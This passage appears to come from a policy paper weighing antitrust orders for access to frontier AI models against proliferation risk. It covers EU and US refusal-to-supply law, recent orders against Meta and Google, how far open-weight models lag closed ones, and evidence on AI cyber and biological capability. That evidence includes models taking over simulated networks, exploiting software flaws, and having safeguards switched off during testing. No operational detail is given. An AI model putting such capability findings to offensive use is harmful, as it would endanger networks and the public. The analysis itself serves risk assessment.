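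This gives developers a reason to be cautious about what they offer. A developer that opens an API may find it harder to close later, under *Aspen Skiing* in America and the Android Auto judgment in Europe, while one that never opens it keeps more freedom to refuse access. If developers withheld more of their best models for fear of a future duty to provide access, these rules could reduce both the supply to rivals and the spread of hazardous capabilities without any authority making an order. It is unclear how many developers consider antitrust law when they plan a release.

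### Zapata Sevilla's case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla, writing six months before the Android Auto judgment, already thought EU law was too ready to order access. He sees a trade-off between increasing competition now among products built on a model and preserving the incentive to develop the next model. He also thinks authorities focus too much on successes. A fair account of whether large technology firms recover their investments has to include failures such as Microsoft's Windows Phone and Google Plus.

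He also sees large firms as an important source of competition for one another. Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google in search, and Google then put AI into its office software, where Microsoft was strong. A rule against using a model to enter neighbouring markets could discourage such challenges. He does not expect mandated access to end once competition arrives, observing that this kind of regulation seems to be expanding in telecommunications after more than twenty years of liberalisation.

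Inge Graef, a competition scholar whose work he discusses, puts more weight on competition among the firms that depend on a dominant supplier. She would make access easier to obtain where customers find it hard to switch and a service improves as more people use it, because a challenger then has little chance of displacing the leader. Others argue that large technology firms have already earned enough from their monopolies to pay for their research, and that innovation by the firms that gain access may outweigh any loss. The Commission relied on such follow-on innovation when it ordered Microsoft to supply information.

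The investment objection is strongest against an order to license weights, because the licensee would get the trained model without paying for the failures along the way. It is weaker against an order for paid API access, because the developer keeps the model and earns money from each request. The effect on investment then depends on the price. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that protecting investment incentives did not justify requiring proof that access was indispensable when the owner had built the platform for others to use. It also allowed Google appropriate payment for the work of opening the platform. Under the Commission's guidelines, a dominant firm can also defend a restriction as necessary to recover its investment in a new product, if it proves this and shows that consumers benefit.

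Zapata Sevilla supports the second premise, about which models are likely to cause disputes. He argues that less capable models raise fewer access problems, and he draws on work by Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, who expect lower barriers to entry for models that serve a particular group of users than for models that serve the general public. Small open-source models may also compete with larger ones by using computing power more efficiently. Disputes should therefore concentrate on broad frontier models, which cost the most to train and have the fewest alternatives.

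But the test he recommends depends less on whether substitutes exist. He accepts that indispensability may be too demanding a condition in digital markets, where no law or physical obstacle prevents another firm from making an alternative. He would relax it and look for objective evidence of an intention to exclude, with *Aspen Skiing* as the example. A refusal would be abusive only if excluding all competition was the sole explanation for it. This standard would be strict, but an authority applying it would judge the developer's motives more than its lead. A developer with a valid reason could refuse access to a model that nobody could replace, while one without a valid reason might have to supply a model that rivals could replace fairly easily.

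### Orders that authorities have made

The orders made so far to benefit AI companies have relied on the looser European approach or on a separate statute. The Italian Competition Authority made the first. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that would exclude competing AI chatbots from WhatsApp by mid-January but leave its own assistant, Meta AI, in place. On 24 December, the authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms immediately while an investigation continued, because it thought the exclusion could cause serious and irreparable harm in the chatbot market (*A576*, 2025).

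The European Commission followed on 9 June 2026 with an order imposing interim measures on Meta (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order covers the WhatsApp for Business API, which companies use to connect their own systems to WhatsApp and exchange messages with customers. The Commission considered the fees Meta introduced in March equivalent in practice to a ban. It found that Meta appeared to be refusing access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

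Those words describe a platform built for others, which was the main fact in the Android Auto case, and the end of earlier access, which is close to the main fact in *Aspen Skiing*. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog, had predicted the Android Auto part. It argued that the judgment prohibited the exclusion because Meta had clearly built its business service for outside companies. MLex reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that competing assistants didn't need WhatsApp.

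Meta has appealed, filing the case at the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports Meta's objection that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. ChatGPT was among the assistants that the ban excluded, so an order of this kind can help a company that already leads in AI.

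The orders against Google came under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes access duties on companies officially designated as gatekeepers. The Commission doesn't have to show that a rival lacks a substitute. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), published by the law firm, describes the two decisions of July 2026. One requires Google to open Android functions that its own assistant, Gemini, already uses, including voice activation and permission to act in other apps. The other requires Google to share anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see, how the results rank and which ones they click. AI services that include online search can apply for the data too.

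Google has asked the General Court to annul both decisions and requested interim relief. BolNews' *Google Fights EU Orders on Search Data & Android Security* reports that the changes should take effect in 2027.

None of these orders gave a rival the use of Meta's or Google's AI model. Zapata Sevilla points out that the DMA's list of core services does not include general-purpose AI models, so the Commission could not simply issue a similar order for one. He discusses a proposal by Philipp Hacker, Johann Cordes and Janina Rochon to amend the DMA to provide for access to such models. If lawmakers adopted a similar amendment, a gatekeeper might have to share a model whether or not rivals had alternatives, and the second premise would no longer describe the law.

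### Security as a reason to refuse

A dominant firm can defend a refusal to give access by showing that it was objectively necessary for a legitimate aim. In the Android Auto case, the Court accepted that Google could refuse if opening the platform would compromise its security or integrity. The same defence would help an AI developer if a new connection would expose its servers to attack. But most concerns about proliferation are about users harming other people with the model, and to refuse access for that reason, the developer would have to rely on the public interest.

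Under the European Commission's guidelines, product safety, network safety and public health can qualify as grounds for refusing supply. The aim has to be genuine and objectively defined, for instance in legislation, official guidance or an impartial technical standard. The AI Act's duty to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattack looks like a good basis for refusing to give model weights to a company with poor security. The defence would be stronger still if a public authority had forbidden supply to certain customers, and the Commission gives a ban on selling dangerous substances as an example. A developer's own safety policy would probably be a weaker basis.

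Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety arguments from dominant firms. Hilti, which made nail guns and the nails for them, claimed to be protecting users from competitors' unsafe nails. The General Court held in 1991 that it was not Hilti's job to take steps on its own initiative against products it considered dangerous. An AI developer could reply that it was only declining to supply its own product, not trying to remove anyone else's. It would still have to show that safety wasn't a pretext for keeping out a competitor.

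The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission won't accept vague or theoretical claims. When AstraZeneca defended its conduct by citing its duty to monitor the safety of its medicines, the General Court noted that the company had no internal documents to support the claim and had acted differently in different countries. A developer that refused a rival on security grounds while supplying less careful customers would have a similar problem. A developer would be much more convincing if it had tested the model for hazardous capabilities before the dispute and applied the same conditions to everyone.

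The refusal must also be proportionate, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. The defence is therefore weaker for refusing API access than for refusing to transfer weights. Where monitoring, identity checks and the power to close accounts would control the danger, the developer should offer access on those terms. None of these measures works once a licensee has the weights on its own machines. In the WhatsApp case, Meta said that AI chatbots had strained systems it had not designed to support them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). MLex reports that the Commission did not think such technical pressures justified exclusion. Meta's complaint was about load on a messaging service, so the Commission's response gives little indication of how it would treat evidence that a model could help with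 a serious cyberattack.

Marginal risk would enter the legal case at this point, because a refusal can hardly be necessary if attackers can already download an equally capable model. Under the strict test, a large lead therefore tends to strengthen both the rival's claim and the developer's defence. An authority that followed the guidelines properly would have to consider the danger before ordering access. Existing law therefore already allows a developer to make part of the argument against mandates, though the developer has to prove it.

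In America a dominant firm can likewise offer a legitimate business reason, and Aspen Skiing lost partly because it failed to persuade the jury it had one. Zapata Sevilla's intent test would be more generous to developers than the Commission's approach. A real security concern would be a reason for refusing access other than excluding rivals, so it would probably defeat the claim even if a milder restriction would have addressed the danger.

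Urgent cases leave less time to test such a defence. The Commission needs only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition to impose interim measures. It gave Meta five working days to comply. An authority would have good reason to limit any interim order to API access, because the Commission could later let a developer close an API that proved unsafe, but nobody could recall leaked weights.

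## How far ahead the leading models are, and for how long

The third premise is that a model without a substitute is ahead of the open-weight frontier. Part of the fifth is that an order gives people access long enough before they would otherwise have had it. Both depend on leads that researchers can measure at least roughly. The leading closed models are several months ahead of any model that can be downloaded, but they are usually much closer to one another. A competition case can easily last longer than the lead that prompted it.

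### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor basis for comparing models over several years because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The index therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks. Two models released years apart may have no test in common, but each shares tests with models released in between. The calculation behind the index is roughly

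expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. Fitting this to all the scores at once produces a value of C for every model, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150 and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 about 126.

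Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best model in the world on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

The result depends on what counts as catching up. The institute redrew its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because it credits open-weight models with catching up as soon as the data can't rule it out. When the institute required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

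The gap in points fits the stricter test better. On an average day the best open-weight model was 8 points behind the best model overall, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score rises about 5 points in four months and 7 in six, and takes almost seven months to rise 8. An authority worried about proliferation should probably work with six or seven months, since it needs to know when attackers will have an equivalent model.

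Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate could understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. The index also leaves out models without enough public scores, which can include the most capable ones that closed developers hold back. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that people running private tests on Chinese open-weight models often use outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model may look weaker than it is.

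The lag also varies considerably from month to month. On a separate index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that a closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The gap narrowed from 9 points to 3 in July, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

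The lag shows no sign of disappearing, though. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at three months and about 7 points, slightly less than in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of the general lag by late November 2026. It did list estimates for two narrower skills, about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

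### The second-best closed model

An open-weight lag of several months supports the third premise, because it means that every leading closed model, including any without a substitute, is ahead of the best open-weight models. But recent scores suggest that a leading model usually has a good substitute in another closed model.

In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. GLM-5.2, then the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index, scored 152.7. A company that OpenAI refused to supply could have switched to Anthropic and lost 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. Someone who could only use open-weight models would have been 8.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

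The two leading closed models of September 2026 were a little further apart, at 167 and 165. A rival refused access to the leader would have lost 2 points by using the second model. Because such a close substitute was on sale, the rival would probably lose a claim for access under the strict European test. If open-weight models were still about 8 points behind the leader, the gap that matters for proliferation was four times the gap between the two closed models.

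An average over 50 benchmarks can hide differences that matter to a particular customer. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on a coding benchmark with 69.9%, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of office workflows, Gemini led with 53.9%, followed by Fable with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%. A company whose product automates office work would find Astra a poor replacement for Gemini, though it could still turn to Fable. A claimant might therefore do better to define its need around one kind of task where a single developer is clearly ahead.

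In 2023 the market was closer to the one assumed in the argument against mandates. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model Meta released four months after GPT-4, scored about 13 points lower. For much of that year, a rival that lost access to GPT-4 could not have bought or downloaded anything as good. This could happen again if one developer made a breakthrough that the others took a year to copy.

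### Whether the dominant firm has the best model

GPT-4 led for much longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

When a competitor is likely to overtake the best model within weeks or months, it is hard to argue that rivals can't duplicate that model or that it is indispensable.

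But that count treats each model separately, and companies often replace their own. When the scores are grouped by company, the leads last much longer. OpenAI led from September 2024 to March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. It led again from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for about three weeks before OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI was still ahead half a year later, according to the June scores.

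Many of these leads were tiny, and Epoch AI warns that some of the changes at the top fall within the margin of error. The index also shifts slightly when the institute adds new data. In the late-May edition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score for two weeks in February and March 2026, but in the June edition it never led. OpenAI's competitors may therefore have been close behind for most of its long run in first place.

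Having the highest benchmark score doesn't make a firm dominant. EU courts generally treat a lasting market share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance. The French authority's figure of more than 84% covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, so one of them would need well over half of that combined share to reach 50%.

Rankings by sales and by scores have also differed. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, against 27% for OpenAI, down from 50% in 2023, and 21% for Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. OpenAI led the capabilities index for most of 2025, even though Menlo estimated that Anthropic earned the most from businesses that year. An authority that looked at consumer chatbots would get a different ranking again, since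 ChatGPT had far more users than Claude.

A firm can become dominant through its distribution, or because its customers find it hard to switch, and stay dominant after its model falls to second or third place. An access order against such a firm could bring a small benefit and a large risk. Its model might be 2 points behind the best one that rivals can buy but still 6 points ahead of the best one that attackers can download. The fourth and sixth premises concern how risk and benefit change with the model's lead, but this model trails the one relevant to competition and is far ahead of the one relevant to proliferation.

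### Cases that outlast the lead

The American case against Google's search engine shows how slow a full competition case can be. The Justice Department sued in October 2020 over the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta found Google liable in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025. The remedies came about 58 months after the complaint, more than eight times the seven months that open-weight models need to make up 8 points. Google appealed in January 2026.

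If somebody had sued over access to GPT-4 the day it was released, and the case had taken just as long, the remedy would arrive in early 2028. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, scored 133 to GPT-4's 126, so people would have been able to download a better model for about three years before the order.

Urgent cases move faster. The Italian authority took ten weeks from Meta's new WhatsApp terms to its interim order, and the Commission took almost eight months. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the first open-weight model to pass its score was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 with a score of 151.4. An order at the Commission's pace would have opened access to GPT-5 at about the time an open-weight model matched it. An order at the Italian pace would have come about six months earlier, while GPT-5 still had most of its lead.

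Whether the duration part of the fifth premise holds therefore depends on how fast the authority acts and which models the order covers.

A fixed order applies to a named model, or to whichever model the firm has on a certain date. Judge Mehta did something similar with data when he required Google to give qualified competitors a one-time snapshot of part of its search index. A fixed order loses its effect as other models improve. If the case took five years, or even one, the order would probably open a model that attackers could already match and that rivals no longer wanted.

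A rolling order applies to each new model the firm releases while the order is in force. A long case delays the start of the order, but each model released after that is covered from its first day, when its lead is greatest. The WhatsApp order shows that authorities are willing to impose continuing duties, though on a platform rather than a model. It can last up to three years, enough time for a leading developer to release many models.

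In the invented example with 1,000 attackers, leaked weights added 20 successful attacks a year to what the best open-weight model already allowed. If a fixed order leads to one leak, and open-weight models close the gap steadily over seven months, the leak adds about 6 attacks in total. If a rolling order leads to a leak of every new model, attackers always have the best closed model, and the extra 20 attacks continue every year. An average like this is less reassuring for a biological weapon, where one success during those seven months could be a catastrophe.

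Rivals would want a rolling order, because no other kind would keep them supplied with a current model. It would be harder to justify, though, because it would cover models that don't exist yet. The authority couldn't know whether each future model would have a substitute, and nobody could have tested those models for hazardous capabilities. Given how often the lead has changed, the firm might well have been overtaken by the time the second or third model came under the order. An authority could deal with some of these problems by reviewing the order at each release, but a four-month review would use up a large part of the lead.

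### Delayed access

One compromise is to order access to every new model only after a delay, so that open-weight models have time to catch up. The delay reduces both the risk and the benefit to rivals.

Suppose a closed model is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model on its release day, and closed and open-weight models both improve steadily by 14 points a year.

| Months from release to access | Points ahead of the best open-weight model | Points behind the developer's newest model |
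| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | about 0 | about 8 |

The middle column shows what attackers would gain from a leak, which is also what rivals would gain over a model they can download for free. An order delayed by seven months is nearly harmless, but it leaves rivals as far behind the developer as they would have been without it. If the delay is short enough to give rivals a real advantage, a leak would give attackers one too.

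Rivals value compatibility and convenience as well as capability. A company that built its product around one developer's model may prefer an old version of that model to another developer's equally capable one, because switching means rewriting instructions and testing everything again. An established API may also be more convenient than running an open-weight model on rented hardware. A delayed access order could still help with these problems at little risk, but it would do little for a company trying to compete with the developer's newest products.

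The published proposal closest to delayed access would open a smaller model instead of an older one. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that the law should make large developers publish scaled-down versions of their biggest closed models, trained in a similar way and distilled from them. Outside safety researchers could then examine the internals of the small models to learn how the large ones work, and the paper cites evidence that methods developed on small models carry over to large ones. The developers would keep the full-scale models closed.

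This avoids the dilemma because a researcher can learn a great deal from a model well behind the frontier. A rival selling a coding tool needs a stronger model, since its customers will compare the tool with ones built on the best models. Requiring analog models to promote competition would therefore have the same problem as a delay. A small model weak enough to add no risk would probably be no better than the open-weight models already available at its size. If distillation from a leading model made it much better than those, it would be more useful to rivals, but somebody would have to check whether it had also acquired hazardous capabilities.

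### Time for defenders

The danger of a one-point lead depends partly on how well defenders have prepared, but the table above treats it as the same at any time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee that models will have a certain dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

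Toner distinguishes between trying to control the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, and trying to control a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Few organisations can build frontier models because they need enormous computing power. The first model to reach a fixed level of capability may also be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner estimates that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch AI has found that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier even sooner, within a year.

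A given attack requires a fixed level of capability, so an attacker doesn't need the best model if last year's is good enough. Toner therefore thinks that trying to contain such abilities indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls and would fail anyway. She would use the buffer before they spread to make society harder to attack, for example by helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

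This view partly weakens the argument against access mandates, because if a hazardous capability will spread within a year whatever the authority does, refusing access can only postpone the danger. But Toner values that delay and supports limited measures to postpone the date a capability becomes widely available. She also considers it useful friction that developers now keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. A mandate that led to a model leaking on release day would remove most of that friction for that model.

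Better forecasting is her other way of lengthening the buffer. If developers test their models early and can predict a dangerous ability before any model has it, defenders can start work sooner without anyone being refused access. An authority considering a mandate could ask for such forecasts, which would make up for some of the time lost through the mandate if defenders acted on them.

The buffer can also partly resolve the dilemma of delayed access. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If defenders get it first and repair the most serious flaws within three months, a leak after that will do much less harm than a leak on the first day. Rivals who get access after three months still have a model 4.5 points ahead of open weights. In this case, a short delay could be worthwhile even though the model keeps more than half of its lead, because the delay reduces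 the risk more than the benefit.

How well this works depends on how quickly defenders can act. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues on similar grounds for giving defenders early access to new models, but notes that repairs are slow. Developers have to test each patch to make sure it doesn't break anything, and the organisations running the software have to test it again before installing it. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Advanced AI currently seems to speed up finding flaws much more than developing patches, so defenders may spend the first months of the buffer with a growing list of unfixed flaws.

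Biological threats are even harder to prepare for. Some of the measures Toner mentions, such as a universal flu vaccine or the capacity to scale up treatments quickly, are likely to take years, so a delay of three or even seven months would help little. Toner expects that some buffers may be too short, especially if AI advances fast enough for several new threats to arrive at once.

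## Whether greater capability means greater hazard

The fourth premise is that a lead in general capability brings a lead in hazardous capability. Epoch AI's general index covers many kinds of task, while hazardous capability is the much narrower matter of how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker carry out a particular kind of attack. The two could easily rise together, because attackers and honest businesses both want a model that can plan, write code and understand technical documents. There is now good evidence that general and hazardous capability rise together for cyberattacks, but the evidence for biological and chemical weapons is weaker and harder to interpret.

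### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and ends in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the simulation. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the newer Mythos Preview was also the first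 model to finish a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulation is easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

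AISI's other measurements suggest that hacking ability has grown about as fast as ordinary programming ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, based on results from METR, a research non-profit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded the cyber trend.

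This fits the fourth premise only as a claim about change over time. The premise must also hold across models available at the same time, because an access mandate would open one model while attackers could still use others.

### The cyber lag of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

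The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it uses only a few simulations, and a model with adequate hacking skills may still stall in one by losing track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

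A cyber lag of 4 to 7 months is close to the general lag of 4 to 6 months, as the premise implies. But AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from its cyber tests. It also says the result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

An early indication comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which AISI tested in July with CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, the American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi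 K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern, with Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but without a verified solution on the hardest set of problems.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% for developing attacks, against 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3's deficit on Artificial Analysis' general index was only 3 points, so an authority that relied on the index would have concluded that opening the leading model could add little danger.

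The Decoder's possible explanation is that distillation through a guarded API might transfer general ability without much hacking ability. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of a Claude model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The explanation is conjecture, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training the model for cyber tasks.

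How much the gap matters depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. At 60%, the chance is almost 100%. Attempts are also cheap. At list prices, AISI puts a full-length run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Against an undefended network, an attacker who keeps trying with a mediocre model could do nearly as well as one with the best model. Against defenders who notice the first failure, the more reliable model would have a much larger advantage.

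### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward both in finding flaws in software and in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two claims separately and found much better evidence for the claim about exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most about exploiting flaws, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of that trend.

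The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, including Anthropic's partners, rose sharply after Mythos Preview arrived, and in May it was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and an older model might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

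Several groups have tried to reproduce the discoveries credited to Mythos Preview with other models, and the results depend heavily on how much help the model gets. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected the flaw, including one of OpenAI's small open-weight models. On a second, subtler flaw, only one model reconstructed the full reasoning, and another classified the code as sound. When Fort later gave six of the models the repaired version of the first function, only one reliably identified it as safe.

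Models did worse when they had to find the flaw in a whole file. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, none of the five models tested, two of them open-source, gave a completely correct answer for the subtler flaw. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers gave each model the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Kimi K2 had done well in Fort's test, where someone had already isolated the relevant code.

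The security company Vidoc got better results by giving models the code in sections. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, it reports that at least one of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fully reproduced each of three findings, and that both models partly reproduced two more. Both are closed models, however, so the test doesn't show what attackers can do with models they download.

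These experiments are good evidence that downloadable models can recognise some serious flaws once somebody has narrowed the search, but poor evidence that the same models would have discovered those flaws first. The testers knew that each piece of code contained a flaw, and they chose the code after Anthropic had announced the flaws. Fort acknowledges that his experiments don't show that open models could find and exploit a flaw from start to finish without help. His company, AISLE, runs its own system for finding flaws and has an interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* is more cautious, concluding that public evidence can't yet separate a model's ability from the effects of its tools and search budget.

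Later work suggests that open-weight models are improving at the next stage too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026) tested twelve set-ups on ten known flaws. Almost every run identified the faulty code, but many couldn't produce an input that triggered the flaw. On the tasks where the set-ups' results differed, models with fewer than 27 billion weights never succeeded. The best set-up with a 27-billion-weight model solved two thirds of those tasks on a single consumer graphics card, though triggering a flaw still falls far short of taking over a machine.

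The leading models' advantage therefore seems to be largest in exploiting flaws. This weakens the case for opening them, because attackers need that skill more than defenders, who can often repair a flaw without building a full attack. But the skill also helps defenders. Epoch AI thinks it is partly why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms, since exploiting a suspected flaw confirms that it is real.

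### Biology and chemistry

In written tests of biology and chemistry, AI models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed that baseline by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

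How well test scores measure hazard depends on whether knowledge is what novices lack. Hong and colleagues examined this in a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biology procedures, some with AI models and the others with only ordinary internet sources. The groups were about equal in size, and 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the other group (five people).

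The trial showed no sign of a large benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. A rough calculation from the completion rates gives a 95% interval in which AI could have lowered the completion rate by about 9 percentage points or raised it by up to 6. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate. The researchers' own estimate of the uplift also had a wide interval. The result may not hold for models newer than those tested, which dated from mid-2025, or for people who have learned to use AI well.

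Developers have been more cautious in their own assessments. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next capability threshold. Anthropic reported these findings itself and chooses its own tests and thresholds, and failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

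Anthropic's finding doesn't contradict the trial, because the two concern different people. A state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so expert advice could be the main thing it lacks, but it may also have experts, in which case a model would add little. Zhang recommends that before testing a model, developers specify the attacker, including their technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time.

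General ability and hazardous knowledge may also be easier to separate in biology than in cyber. A developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites experiments in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk. It also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which found one version of the method ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If it does work in biology, a model could be well ahead in general capability with no lead in biological hazard. But an authority couldn't easily order filtering for a model that already exists, because developers have to do it before training.

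### Three ways the link can fail

Hazard may rise in steps. Suppose a leading model has a capability score of 100, the best open-weight model has a score of 80, and an attack becomes possible only when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

| Capability the attack requires | Possible with the open-weight model? | Possible with the leading model? | What opening the leading model adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
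| 70 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 90 | No | Yes | The whole attack |
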